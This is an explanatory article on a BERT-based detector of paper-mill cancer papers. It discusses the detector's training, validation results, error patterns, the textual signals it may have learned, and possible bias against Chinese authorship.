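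The mean also ignores the order of the sentences, although a template may prescribe their order as well as their phrases. The team tested whether order would help by feeding BERT's sentence probabilities into a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights each input and converts the weighted sum into a probability. It could learn, for example, that a high score in the last sentence was better evidence than a high score in the first. The regression did no better than the mean, so the team kept the mean.

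This is reasonable evidence that the position of high and low scores adds little. It does not show whether the links between sentences matter, because the logistic regression received only a probability for each sentence. Without the words, it could not detect whether two sentences contradicted or repeated each other. Testing that would require a model that processes the abstract as a whole.

### Training, tuning and the threshold

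The team divided the 4,404 labelled papers at random into three sets, keeping mill papers and controls in nearly equal numbers in each.

| Set | Mill papers | Controls | Total | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,541 | 1,541 | 3,082 (70%) | Adjusting the model's parameters |
| Optimisation | 385 | 386 | 771 (17.5%) | Choosing the settings for training |
| Internal validation | 276 | 275 | 551 (12.5%) | Testing the finished model |

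The researchers divided the collection by paper, so all the sentences of an abstract stayed in the same set. If they had divided it by sentence, the model could have trained on nine sentences of an abstract, been tested on the tenth, and done well by recognising the gene's name. Dividing by paper prevents this, but two papers built from one template can still end up in different sets. Results on the 551 papers therefore show how well the model handles new papers much like its examples, but less about how it would handle papers from an unfamiliar mill.

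Scancar and colleagues used the optimisation set to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. These typically include the learning rate (how far the parameters shift after each batch), the batch size and the number of passes through the data. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 examples and three passes for a group of standard language tasks, and tried four learning rates. Scancar and colleagues ran 150 trials, each normally a separate round of training with a different combination of settings. They do not give the final settings in the main text.

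Trying so many combinations makes the separate test set essential. If a model is right about 90% of the time, chance alone will typically move its measured accuracy on 771 papers by about one percentage point. Among 150 equally good versions with independent errors, the top scorer would look nearly three points better than it really was. The effect would be smaller in practice, because all the versions are tested on the same papers and make many of the same mistakes. But the winner's score on the optimisation set would still overstate its accuracy, so the team measured performance on papers that had not been used to choose it.

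The published figures are for one final model. The QUT team does not report in the paper's main text how much the detector's results would change if they repeated the training. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger version of BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they repeated it with the examples in a different order and new starting weights in the head, and kept the best result. They did not report this problem for the smaller version, which the QUT team used.

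The last setting was the threshold, which the team chose to favour specificity. Scancar and colleagues do not give its value in the main text or specify which papers they used to choose it. Choosing it on the test papers would make the test results look slightly too good, but they say they tuned the model on the training and optimisation sets, which suggests that they avoided this.

Specificity takes priority because the model screens so many papers. If at least 80% of the 2.6 million cancer papers are genuine, each percentage point of specificity lost adds more than 21,000 false flags. A journal screening a few hundred submissions a year could accept a lower threshold, since its staff could check each flagged manuscript.

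### Why the team chose the original BERT

By the time the team began, researchers had developed many variants of BERT, some designed for medical text. Scancar and colleagues compared the original BERT with five of these variants.

| Model | Main difference from BERT |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Longer pretraining on much more general text |
| BioBERT | Additional pretraining on biomedical papers |
| PubMedBERT | Pretraining from scratch on biomedical papers, with a vocabulary to match |
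| Longformer | Accepts inputs of about 4,000 tokens |
| Clinical Longformer | A Longformer with additional pretraining on hospital records |

They wanted to test whether biomedical pretraining or a longer input would help. PubMedBERT, for example, has single tokens for many medical terms that BERT breaks into pieces. The Longformer models can take in a whole abstract, so they could in principle detect contradictions and repetitions that are lost when the text is split.

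The team selected BERT for its "strong performance and relatively low computational cost". The main text gives no scores for the other five models, so it is unclear whether BERT scored highest or only close to the highest. BioBERT and PubMedBERT are about the same size as BERT and need about as much computation, so the team presumably found that biomedical pretraining brought no worthwhile gain. The Longformers need more computation, which is a stronger reason to reject them because the team had to process about 2.6 million abstracts.

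BERT, which was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, does as well on cancer research as a model pretrained on biomedical papers. This may be because the task depends more on general phrasing than on understanding the science, or because 3,082 papers are enough to teach BERT the vocabulary it needs. The published comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

*Pub-Guard-LLM* provides similar evidence. Chen, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned five language models to predict retraction and tested them on a general set of biomedical articles and on four sets about particular cancers. They reported F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of flagged papers that were flagged correctly, on a scale from 0 to 100. SciBERT, a scientific variant of BERT with 110 million parameters, averaged 66.0. Llama-3.1, a general model about 70 times larger with 8 billion parameters, averaged 66.8,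 and its biomedical counterpart Bio-Llama averaged 64.6. These scores are not comparable with the QUT detector's, because retraction is a broader target and the test papers were different, but they suggest that the choice of language model matters less in this kind of work than one might expect.

The comparison also leaves out simpler methods. A classifier that counted words and short phrases would need far less computation, and might do nearly as well if templates consist largely of stock phrases. Scancar and colleagues do not report such a test in the main text, but they acknowledge that they evaluated "only a limited set of configurations" and that less demanding methods might be as effective. Other researchers could run one, because the PubMed records, the Retraction Watch database and the lists of suspected mill papers are all public. They could not test the QUT model itself, because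 the team has withheld its code and fine-tuned models to keep them from people who want to evade detection.

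## How well the model did on papers it had not seen

Scancar and colleagues first tested the model on the internal validation set, the 551 labelled papers they had kept out of training and tuning. The mill papers in this set came from the Retraction Watch database, as did the mill papers used for training.

| Internal test | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper-mill papers | 239 | 37 | 276 |
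| Controls | 12 | 263 | 275 |

The model flagged 239 of the 276 mill papers, a sensitivity of 87%, and cleared 263 of the 275 controls, a specificity of 96%. Altogether, it classified 502 of the 551 papers correctly, an accuracy of 91%.

QUT's press release said the model identified 91% of suspicious papers, and the trade site Biocompare repeated the mistake in *Machine Learning Tool Exposes Paper Mill Activity in Cancer Research*. The model identified 87% of them (its sensitivity), and the 91% figure also counts the controls that it cleared. The release also described the test examples as "verified", but their labels came from Retraction Watch's tag and from the team's proxies for genuine research.

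The difference is only a few points here, but accuracy depends on the mix of papers. If one in ten papers came from a mill, instead of half, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of 95%, but the model would still miss 13% of the mill papers.

Scancar and colleagues did not compute confidence intervals for these results, on the ground that they had estimated performance on fixed validation sets. But the 275 controls are a sample, and another 275 chosen in the same way would have given a slightly different specificity. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, estimates how large such differences could be:

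(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 263/275, n is 275, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which gives a range of 92.5% to 97.5% (this reference's own calculation). The false-alarm rate for papers like these controls could therefore plausibly be between 2.5% and 7.5%, a threefold range that matters a great deal when a model screens millions of papers. The interval allows only for chance in the selection of papers, not for wrong labels or differences between the controls and other genuine research.

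### Papers listed by image experts

For the external test, the team used papers that image-integrity experts had listed online as suspected mill products. These experts, often called sleuths, search published figures for signs of manipulation. Anonymous PubPeer contributors have gathered many of the lists into a "Spreadsheet of spreadsheets". The team took the listed papers that were also in its cancer corpus and removed any that overlapped with the Retraction Watch set, which left 3,094. It added 3,100 new controls, which it also checked on PubPeer.

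| External test | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill papers | 2,698 | 396 | 3,094 |
| Controls | 27 | 3,073 | 3,100 |

Sensitivity was again 87%, while specificity rose to 99% and accuracy to 93%.

The sensitivity is the more informative result because the model found the same share of mill papers in the external test as in the internal test, even though the papers came from different sources. Retraction Watch had labelled the mill papers used for both training and the internal test, so the model could have scored well there by learning which papers Retraction Watch tends to tag. For the external test, experts had chosen the papers using evidence from figures, which the model never received. Springer Nature published the most papers in the experts' set, while Wiley published the most in the Retraction Watch set. The experts' papers also peak in 2019 and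 2020 instead of 2022.

Scancar and colleagues call the experts' dataset "entirely independent from Retraction Watch". No paper is in both sets, but they cover similar subjects. Titles in both often mention microRNAs, long non-coding RNAs or lung cancer, and most of the authors are at Chinese institutions. If the model had learned to flag papers by subject, it would do about equally well in either test. Papers built from the same template may also be in both sets, since one journal's retraction of a mill's paper does not remove the mill's other papers from the literature.

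Errors in the experts' lists could instead make the model's sensitivity look too low. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who have never dealt with a mill sometimes manipulate images. Some of the 396 papers that the model "missed" may therefore not be mill products, in which case its true sensitivity to this kind of mill paper would be higher than 87%.

The control papers were new to the model, but the team again drew them from Nordic institutions and the same four elite journals. The 99% specificity therefore shows that the model rarely flags new papers similar to the genuine ones it was trained on.

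The external controls may have been easier than the internal ones. The model flagged 4.4% of the controls in the internal test but only 0.9% in the external test. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the Wilson interval for the external specificity, 98.7% to 99.4%, is entirely above the internal one. One difference between the sets is that Scancar and colleagues do not mention any highly cited Taiwanese papers among the external controls. Papers from Taiwan and China made up 32% of the controls in the original collection, which would be about 88 of the 275 in the internal test.

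If the other 187 internal controls had the same 0.9% false-alarm rate as the external ones, they would account for one or two of the 12 false alarms. The remaining ten or so would have come from the 88 Taiwanese and Chinese papers, a rate of about 12%. This is an inference from the totals, and the main text does not identify which controls the model flagged. If it is right, specificity was higher in the external test because that test left out the hardest controls.

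### Papers with wrong cells or sequences

The team also ran the model on 873 cancer papers in which earlier investigators had found problems with the materials. Some of the papers reported RNA or DNA sequences that did not match their supposed target or that nobody could verify. Others had problems with their cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories grow for years from a single sample. A cell line can differ from its label, usually because other cells have contaminated it. Byrne recognised one such line, SMMC-7721, in a retracted liver cancer paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature journal retracts error-ridden cancer biology paper cited nearly 200 times* (2026).

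The 873 papers came from three studies that Byrne co-authored. Oste and colleagues (2024) looked for cell lines that they could not trace or verify. Park and colleagues (2022) checked sequences in human gene research, and Pathmendra and colleagues (2024) did the same for papers in two prominent cancer journals, *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene*. The team removed 29 papers that were also in its training and testing sets.

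| Source | Cancer papers | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oste and colleagues | 193 | 130 | 67% |
| Park and colleagues | 567 | 425 | 75% |
| Pathmendra and colleagues | 113 | 75 | 66% |
| All three | 873 | 630 | 72% |

Nobody has established how many of the papers came from mills, so these percentages do not measure the model's sensitivity. An honest laboratory can order the wrong sequence or grow a contaminated cell line without knowing it. If about four fifths of the papers came from mills and the model performed as it had in the other tests, it would flag roughly 70% of all the papers. Other combinations of mill share and model performance would fit the result equally well. Scancar and colleagues had expected the model to flag most but not all of the papers, and did not present the exercise as a measure of performance.

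The result is still informative because the investigators found the errors by checking materials, and the model had no information about those errors. If its scores were unrelated to research quality, it should flag papers with faulty materials no more often than similar papers with sound ones. It flagged 72% of the 873 papers with faulty materials, compared with 9.87% of the whole cancer corpus.

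That comparison overstates the model's performance, however. The whole corpus includes surgery, epidemiology and patient care, whereas the 873 papers are mostly laboratory studies of the kind that mills favour. The model might have flagged many of them for their subject alone.

A later study offers a somewhat closer comparison for the papers from *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene*. Barnett's group ran the model on 33,159 papers from 20 high-impact journals in molecular oncology, the study of cancer at the level of genes and molecules. The model flagged 4,085 of them, or 12.3%, according to the Chinese news article *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026). The 66% rate for papers with sequence errors is more than five times as high. Papers in leading journals can still be flagged, even though a third of the model's training controls came from elite journals.

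Subject matter could still explain part of that gap, because the papers with errors all reported experiments that used these sequences. A stricter test would compare the papers with errors to papers from the same journals and years that reported similar experiments with correct sequences. Scancar and colleagues do not describe such a comparison in the main text.

### Which papers the model got wrong

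Scancar and colleagues combined the errors from the internal and external tests, saying that the two sets had similar characteristics. There were 39 false positives among 3,375 controls and 433 false negatives among 3,370 mill papers. The team considered the false positives too few to reveal general patterns, and the main text does not break them down by year, publisher or cancer type. The external test supplied 92% of the controls, so the combined false-positive rate of 1.2% mostly reflects the external result.

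The team compared the false negatives, the papers the model missed, with all 6,745 papers in the two tests. The last column of this table was added to their figures.

| Characteristic | Share of false negatives | Share of all test papers | Highest possible share of mill papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2014 | 12% | 3% | about 6% |
| Published in 2015 | 13% | 5% | about 10% |
| Rapamycin Press | 7% | 3% | about 6% |
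| John Wiley and Sons | 14% | 12% | about 24% |
| Gastric cancer | 8% | 4% | about 8% |
| Liver cancer | 10% | 6% | about 12% |
| Colorectal cancer | 12% | 8% | about 16% |
| Lung cancer | 12% | 8% | about 16% |

The team concluded that all of these groups were overrepresented among the false negatives. But only a mill paper can be a false negative, and half of the test papers were controls. Any characteristic more common in mill papers than in controls will therefore look overrepresented, even if the model misses mill papers with that characteristic no more often than other mill papers.

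Gastric cancer papers, for example, account for 4% of the 6,745 test papers, or about 270. If all 270 were mill papers, they would make up 8% of the mill papers, the same as their share of the false negatives. The published figures therefore do not show that the model has particular trouble with gastric cancer, the other three cancers or papers published by Wiley. The comparison by country has the same weakness. Scancar and colleagues report P values below 0.001 for these differences, but a small P value does not correct for an unsuitable comparison group.

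The evidence for 2014 is stronger. About 52 of the missed papers date from that year, and the tests included only about 200 papers from 2014. Even if all of those were mill papers, the model missed about a quarter of them, compared with 13% of mill papers from all years. The excess for 2015 is smaller but also remains under this assumption, while the excess for Rapamycin Press could be due to rounding.

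The model may do worse on these years because its training papers peak in 2022. If mills have changed their templates over time, it was trained on fewer examples of the older ones. Scancar and colleagues suggest more generally that the missed papers may reflect "blind spots in the training data".

The team also found slightly more epidemiology papers among the false negatives than in the test papers as a whole. This comparison probably understates the difference, because the test papers include the Nordic controls, where epidemiology is likely to be more common than among mill papers. A fabricated population study would share much of its vocabulary with those controls, which could lower its score. Otherwise, the team's analysis of the missed papers' wording found only general cancer terms.

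### Ordinary papers from ordinary journals

Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test looks more accurate when its developers try it on severely ill patients and healthy volunteers than when doctors use it on people with vague symptoms. The QUT team tested its model on papers that had already attracted suspicion and on controls chosen because they were unlikely to attract it. Most cancer papers fall between these groups, and many are routine studies in mid-ranking journals.

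Neither specificity figure covers honest gene research from Chinese hospitals, so the model could wrongly flag 20% of those studies without changing the test results. The sensitivity figures also don't cover mill papers that nobody has caught yet.

When Barnett's group published its study of the 20 journals, Adam Day of Clear Skies, which sells a competing tool, said it was unclear whether false positives had affected the findings. According to 许, Barnett replied that the 4,085 flagged papers might include some genuine research, but that the sample was large enough for the overall trends to hold. A large sample reduces the effect of random errors, but it does not help if the model tends to flag one kind of honest paper, because the number of false flags then grows in proportion to the sample.

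Measuring the false-alarm rate for routine research would take far less work than verifying thousands of training papers. Investigators could check the data and materials behind, say, 300 ordinary gene studies. If all 300 proved genuine and the model had flagged 15 of them, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. Getting the raw data would be the hard part, because authors may refuse to share them or may no longer have them, and the studies that investigators could verify might not be typical of the rest.

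## What is known about the textual signals the model learned

Nobody has published an account of which words or patterns raise a paper's score. Scancar and colleagues write that they cannot directly identify the features BERT uses because of the "non-explainability" of deep learning models. What the model learned is spread across 110 million parameters, none of which corresponds to a phrase that a person could look up.

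News coverage was more definite. QUT said in its press release that the model recognised "subtle textual 'fingerprints'" of paper mills, and ecancer's *New tool exposes scale of fake research flooding cancer science* (2026) reprinted the release almost word for word. Business Standard (2026) more cautiously presented fingerprints as the idea behind the study. Barnett also hedged in the release, saying that mills are "most likely" relying on boilerplate templates.

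The release also mentions "awkward phrasing" as a habit of mills, but not as something the model detects. A different tool, the Problematic Paper Screener, searches for tortured phrases. Scancar and colleagues do not report in the main text whether the papers they flagged contain such phrases.

Other descriptions refer to structure. Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina wrote of "recurrent linguistic and structural patterns" in a BMJ editorial quoted by Pakenham-Walsh (2026). The model scores each sentence separately, so it can respond to the structure of a sentence but not to the structure of a whole abstract.

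### The argument for templates

Scancar and colleagues attribute the model's success to paper mills' use of templates. They argue that mills reuse text, including in titles and abstracts, so a classifier can learn the reused wording and find it in new papers.

There is good evidence that suspected mills reuse text. Besides the TPD52L2 papers, Scancar and colleagues cite earlier reports of identical layouts and nearly identical figure legends. Full Fact's *Paper Mills* adds that templated papers often have the same figures and tables as the study they copy. Most of this evidence concerns the body of the papers.

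There is less evidence that templates are used in titles and abstracts. Scancar and colleagues write only that templates "likely extend" to them. The formulaic osteosarcoma titles that González-Márquez and colleagues found give this claim some independent support. But a careful mill has a reason to vary the abstract more than the rest of the paper, because it is the part that most people read.

The classifier found 87% of the mill papers in both tests on new papers. Scancar and colleagues conclude that this supports the hypothesis that mills "can rely on textual templates". But the model would do equally well if it had learned some other difference between the mill papers and the controls. They accept that some signals may reflect regional writing styles, terminology or research topics, but point out that the model wrongly flagged few controls. This does not rule out topic as an explanation,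 because a model that classified papers by topic might also wrongly flag few of these controls.

### Four candidate signals

The examples in this table are invented, and nobody knows how the real model would score them.

| Possible signal | Example | Why an honest paper might share it |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence pattern | "Knockdown of XYZ1 inhibited the proliferation, migration and invasion of gastric cancer cells." | It is the usual way to report a common experiment |
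| Favoured topic | Any sentence about a microRNA in lung cancer | Many laboratories study the subject |
| Generic justification | "However, the role of XYZ1 in gastric cancer remains unclear." | It is often true |
| Prestige or house style | "Here, we show that…" (which might lower the score) | Journals and their copy editors favour certain phrases |

One sentence can contain several signals. The knockdown sentence has both a stock pattern and a favoured topic. "With less XYZ1, the stomach tumour cells stopped spreading" has only the topic, and "Removal of the dam inhibited the growth, migration and spawning of trout" has only the pattern. A model that had learned the pattern should give the trout sentence a fairly high score, while one that had learned only the topic should not.

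Topic is a strong alternative to the template explanation because mills heavily favour certain subjects. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) linked 1,165 of 2,961 retracted papers in that field, or 39%, to paper mills. MicroRNAs and long non-coding RNAs, both types of non-coding RNA, are common in the titles of the QUT team's mill papers. The team lists the most frequent single words, pairs and triples in those titles in supplementary file 4. These counts describe the model's input but don't show what it learned. Identifying phrases that could separate mill papers from controls would also require counts for the controls, which the main text does not give.

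*Analysis of Cancer Research Discussion Text and References*, by Annie Whamond, Barnett and Byrne, gives some support to the idea that generic justifications are a sign of mill papers. The researchers compared 22 retracted mill papers from eight high-impact cancer journals with 50 papers from the same journals and 50 from eight other high-impact journals that had no paper-mill retractions. They classified every sentence in the discussion sections by its purpose. The mill papers had a higher share of sentences that gave background and cited new references, so that part of the discussion served as a redundant second introduction. The comparison within the same journals makes journal prestige an unlikely explanation, although 22 papers is a small sample. The QUT model never receives the discussion section, and the study did not examine abstracts, which may contain the same kind of padding in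 one or two sentences.

House style could affect both the mill papers and the controls. The model may have learned to give low scores to the typical phrasing of *Cell* and the other elite journals among its controls. It must have learned more than that, because it flagged only 12 of the 275 controls in the internal test, and about 90 of the 275 were randomly chosen Nordic papers. In the mill papers, a phrase such as "the present study" might come from a publisher's copy editors, who would impose it on honest and fraudulent authors alike. But sensitivity stayed at 87% when the most common publisher changed from Wiley to Springer Nature, which suggests that the model does not depend much on one publisher's style.

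Supplementary file 7 contains the titles and abstracts of three retracted mill papers that the model classified correctly with high probability. The model received only this text for each paper, but the team does not identify in the main text which sentences or words produced the high scores.

### Linguistic studies of retracted papers

Bless, Waldis and colleagues (2025) looked for the signals directly. In *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, they compared retracted papers from all fields with highly cited papers from the same years and fields. In computer science, the retracted papers overused "becoming more and more" and "developed rapidly". In the physical sciences, they overused adverbs such as "vigorously" and "organically". The highly cited papers more often contained cautious or precise terms such as "likely" and "i.e." The study gives no examples from medicine.

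Their list for the physical sciences also includes "erefore", which they attribute to an error in converting PDF files. Its frequency probably reflects how some publishers typeset their papers. A classifier could still use "erefore" successfully, and accuracy alone would not reveal that the classifier had learned about typesetting instead of fraud.

Bless and colleagues measured repetition with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A text that never repeats a word has a ratio of 1. For nouns in whole texts, the ratio averaged 0.571 in retracted papers and 0.679 in the others. If one picked a paper at random from each group, the retracted one would have the more varied nouns about 33% of the time. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, and Bless and colleagues do not mention correcting for length in their account of the test.

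The difference nearly disappeared within single sentences, where the averages were 0.924 and 0.946. Lower lexical diversity is therefore unlikely to explain much of the QUT model's success, because the model scores sentences separately.

Overconfidence, by contrast, can show in a single sentence. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Khuder (2025) had 20 doctoral researchers analyse retracted papers they had chosen. AlphaGalileo's *Five early warning signs of research misconduct* lists grandiose conclusions and inaccurate terminology among the recurring problems they found. The grandiose conclusions fit the shortage of words like "likely" that Bless and colleagues found. But the doctoral researchers knew the papers were retracted, so they may have been quicker to notice faults.

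Bless and colleagues also trained classifiers, the best of which reached an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1 for paper-mill papers, but only 0.80 for papers retracted for falsified or fabricated data. The controls were highly cited papers in both cases, so if the controls' prestige explained everything, the two scores should have been similar. The gap suggests that mill papers have something distinctive in their text, though the falsification classifier had fewer examples, and some falsified papers may come from prestigious laboratories.

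The researchers also tried a simpler method that records only which words occur in a text. Its best settings excluded nouns and adjectives, such as "microRNA" and "lung", and in most domains used only verbs and adverbs. It still reached 0.85 for paper-mill papers. This is fairly good evidence that mill papers differ in more than topic, although verbs can also reveal a topic ("transfected" suggests a cell laboratory).

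### What happens when the controls are more alike

If a classifier relies on topic or prestige, it should do worse when the controls match the paper-mill papers in topic or journal. Two other groups have chosen controls this way.

In *Automated Detection of Fake Biomedical Papers*, Hussain, Sabel and colleagues took 4,634 retracted papers from the 20 journals with the most fakes. They searched PubMed for controls using 150 keywords from the fakes' titles. In *Predicting retracted research*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2025) paired each retracted paper with another from the same journal and year.

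| Study | Papers to detect | Controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scancar and colleagues | Paper-mill papers on cancer | Elite journals, highly cited Taiwanese papers, Nordic papers | 91% to 93% accuracy |
| Bless and colleagues | Paper-mill papers in all fields | Highly cited papers, same year and field | F1 of 0.93 |
| Hussain and colleagues | Biomedical papers retracted for any of 41 reasons | Papers with similar keywords | At most 79% accuracy from text alone |
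| Fletcher and Stevenson | Papers retracted for any reason | Same journal and year | 61% accuracy with BERT, 68% with the best model |

Performance falls as the controls become more similar to the target papers, as one would expect if models can use shortcuts on the easier tests. But the target also becomes broader, and honest errors or authorship disputes may leave no trace in an abstract. The methods also differ, since Fletcher and Stevenson adjusted only the top layers of BERT, while Hussain and colleagues fed BERT's output into a separate classifier. None of these comparisons shows how far the QUT model's accuracy would fall with matched controls.

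The QUT team could find this out by matching mill papers with other papers by journal, year and, where possible, topic, although some of the controls would be undetected mill papers. *Retractions Revisited* (2026), a study of language in fraudulent papers, shows that such matching is practical. It matched 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 others by journal and year, and 98% of the pairs also by topic.

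### Copied phrasing and chatbot rewriting

Suppose a doctoral student has done real experiments on a microRNA and must write an abstract in a second language. The student borrows sentence patterns from six recent papers on the same molecule, two of which are undetected mill products. The model would probably give the abstract a high score whether it had learned sentence patterns or topics. So even if the template explanation is entirely correct, the text cannot show whether anyone did the experiments.

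Scancar and colleagues allow for this case and for the reverse, in which a mill copies a genuine paper. If a mill built its template from a genuine study, that study would match the template better than almost any other paper. Bless and colleagues add that the language they associate with misconduct may also come, unintentionally, from cheap translation and rewriting services.

A mill could ask a chatbot to reword a templated abstract without changing its content. "Knockdown of XYZ1 inhibited cell growth and invasion" might become "When we silenced XYZ1, the cells divided more slowly and spread less." If the model relies on stock phrases, the rewording should lower the score, and the detector may miss the paper. If the model relies on topic, the score should hardly change, because the gene, the cancer and the experiment are the same.

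Mills could evade a detector based on phrasing more easily than one based on topic, because they could reword their papers, but a topic-based detector would flag more honest researchers who work on popular subjects. Scancar and colleagues expect mills to adapt, and they warn that generative AI might make fabricated text even harder to distinguish from genuine text. Most of their training papers date from before chatbots were widely used, so the training set contains few mill papers written with one.

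Papers written with chatbots may still be formulaic. Nature's *Low-quality papers based on public health data are flooding the scientific literature* (2025) reported an analysis that found thousands of formulaic papers based on five open health databases, which may have come from people using language models or from paper mills. A detector could learn these formulas too, but only after someone had identified enough of the papers to train it.

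### Tests that could separate the signals

The team could test the effect of rewording by having a chatbot reword the 239 mill abstracts that the model correctly flagged in the internal test, then scoring them again. They would need to reword the controls too, in case a chatbot's style alone changes the scores. Scancar and colleagues do not report such a test in the main text.

The main text does not report two tests that would examine the role of topic more directly. In the first, the researchers would mask every gene, RNA and cancer name with a neutral placeholder, retrain the model and repeat the validation. If sensitivity and specificity barely changed, those names could not be essential. In the second, they would train a model on the names alone. If that model did nearly as well as the original, topic would be enough to explain the published results, whatever the original had learned.

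A third method measures each word's effect on the score by deleting one word at a time and recalculating. For instance, a sentence's score might fall from 0.93 to 0.60 without "knockdown" but only to 0.92 without "gastric" (invented figures). This works on a finished model, even though BERT's parameters are difficult to interpret. The results can be misleading when several words carry the same information, because deleting any one of them changes little. Listing the sentences with the highest scores would be even easier, since the model already calculates those scores. The main text includes no such list or word-level analysis.

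In a related test on other classifiers, Fletcher and Stevenson removed one kind of information at a time and retrained their simpler models. Average accuracy was about 64.5% with everything included. It was lowest without the publication year (64.1%) and highest without the abstract (65.5%). The models therefore did no worse without abstracts, but the differences are too small to support a firm ranking of the kinds of information.

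Hussain and colleagues ranked the features of their best classifier. Chinese affiliation and an undisclosed item of metadata came first, followed by features that included vocabulary from particular biomedical fields and certain verbs. This suggests that the classifier used both topic and phrasing, at least for their data.

Classifiers can also generate reasons for their decisions, as *Pub-Guard-LLM* does. Its developers tested the explanations for coherence and other qualities, but a coherent explanation may not describe what produced the classification. *Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature* measures seven kinds of signal separately, including tortured phrases, formulaic structure and similarity between documents, so an investigator can see which of them a paper shows.

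Publishing the signals would also help mills avoid them. Hussain and colleagues withheld their list of important words for that reason and offered it only to trusted researchers. Bless and colleagues released their code and trained models, arguing that secrecy "is rarely an effective strategy in the long term". The QUT team has kept its model private, so for now only its members and people they give access to can run these tests on it.

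## Whether the model detects paper mills or Chinese authorship

Most of the retracted papers used to train the model came from Chinese institutions, but only 5% of the controls did. The model could therefore have scored well in training by recognising how Chinese researchers write, or what they write about. If it did, it would also give high scores to honest Chinese research. Scancar and colleagues tried to prevent this through their choice of controls, but they accept that "a residual risk remains".

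The model does not receive affiliations, but an abstract can reveal them indirectly. Mandarin has no equivalent of "the" and does not mark most plurals, so its speakers may use articles and plurals differently in English. Subject matter is another clue, since stomach and liver cancer are common in China. Scancar and colleagues note that the cell lines BGC-823 and BEL-7402 appear almost exclusively in papers from Chinese institutions.

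Both cell lines are also misidentified. A sentence that names BGC-823 is therefore a sign of Chinese authorship and faulty materials, and possibly of a paper mill. Training on labelled sentences would not teach the model to tell these three apart.

### The team's defence

As a first safeguard, the team included 701 papers from China and Taiwan among the 2,202 controls. The team also cites the model's errors in the two validation tests, where it wrongly flagged 39 of 3,375 controls and missed 433 mill papers. Of the missed papers, 90% had a first author in China, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests.

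If the model treated Chinese writing as a sign of fraud, the argument goes, it would rarely miss a Chinese mill paper, so most of its misses should come from other countries. Scancar and colleagues conclude that the large number of Chinese papers among the misses "somewhat ameliorated" the concern. They say they would worry about discrimination if any country were overrepresented among the false positives.

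### Chinese papers among the misses

The 90% should be compared with the Chinese share of the 3,370 mill papers, not with the 47% figure, which includes the controls. The main text does not give that share, but the published totals narrow it down. The estimates below are this reference's own calculations.

Of the 6,745 papers in the tests, 47%, or about 3,170, were Chinese. If all of these were mill papers, they would make up 94% of the mill papers. Any Chinese controls would lower that share. The internal test probably had about 13, or 5% of its 275 controls. The number in the external test is uncertain, because Scancar and colleagues say only that its controls were papers from Nordic institutions and other papers in the four elite journals, and some of the latter may be Chinese.

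| Chinese controls in both tests (assumed) | Chinese share of mill papers | Chinese mill papers missed | Other mill papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 94% | 390 of 3,157 (12%) | 43 of 213 (20%) |
| 137 | 90% | 390 of 3,033 (13%) | 43 of 337 (13%) |
| 280 | 86% | 390 of 2,890 (13%) | 43 of 480 (9%) |

With 137 Chinese controls, Chinese papers would make up 90% of the mill papers and 90% of the misses, as expected if country made no difference. With only 13, the model would have missed Chinese mill papers less often than others, the pattern the team was trying to rule out. The published percentages are rounded, so the 20% in the first row could be from about 17% to 25%.

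The team's claim would hold only if there were well over 137 Chinese controls. The 280 in the last row would be 8% of all controls, compared with 5% in the training collection. Even then, Chinese papers would be overrepresented among the misses by about four percentage points, far less than the 43-point gap between 47% and 90%.

Cheng, Yang and Allen also found a share of around 90% among retracted paper-mill papers in all subjects. According to their abstract, reproduced in *Tracking the Retracted Paper Mill Articles* (Price, 2026), 9,137 of 10,409 papers, or 87.8%, came from China. The share in cancer research may be different.

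The team does not mention better evidence for the model in the same figures. A rule that flagged only papers with a Chinese first author would miss every mill paper from elsewhere. The model caught 170 of 213 such papers (about 80%) in the first row of the table and 294 of 337 (about 87%) in the second, so it must have learned something that also applies to mill papers from outside China.

No one could have detected this from overall accuracy. The country rule would have correctly classified 97% of the test papers in the first row and 93% of those in the second. The model's accuracy across both tests was 93%.

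Catching mill papers from countries other than China does not rule out a language effect, because the author and the mill may be in different countries. Scancar and colleagues cite Anna Abalkina's investigation of a Russian mill that sold publications to more than 800 scholars in at least 39 countries. If a Chinese mill sells a manuscript to a client in another country, the text may still have the phrasing of a Mandarin speaker.

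### How few genuine Chinese papers the tests contained

Missed papers are also only indirect evidence of how often the model flags honest Chinese research, which is the main concern. A model could miss 13% of mill papers from every country and still wrongly flag genuine papers from China far more often than those from Norway. The team would have to test the model on many genuine Chinese papers to detect this bias.

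The internal test had about 13 Chinese controls, all from the four elite journals. Even if the model flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate for similar papers could be as high as 21%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Any Chinese controls in the external test also came from those four journals.

The main text does not report whether any country was overrepresented among the 39 false positives, although the team says this would be concerning. The gap in specificity between the two tests suggests that Taiwanese and Chinese papers may have been overrepresented, since they may account for about ten of the 12 internal false positives. The team could check this by listing the country of each of the 39 papers.

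The Taiwanese controls may make the model rely less on Mandarin speakers' English, but they do less to reduce its reliance on subjects and materials common in mainland China, such as the BGC-823 cell line.

### Evidence from the wider literature

When the team ran the model on the whole cancer corpus, it flagged 36% of the Chinese papers and left about 320,000 unflagged. This is strong evidence that the model does not simply detect Chinese authorship, because a model that did would have flagged most of them.

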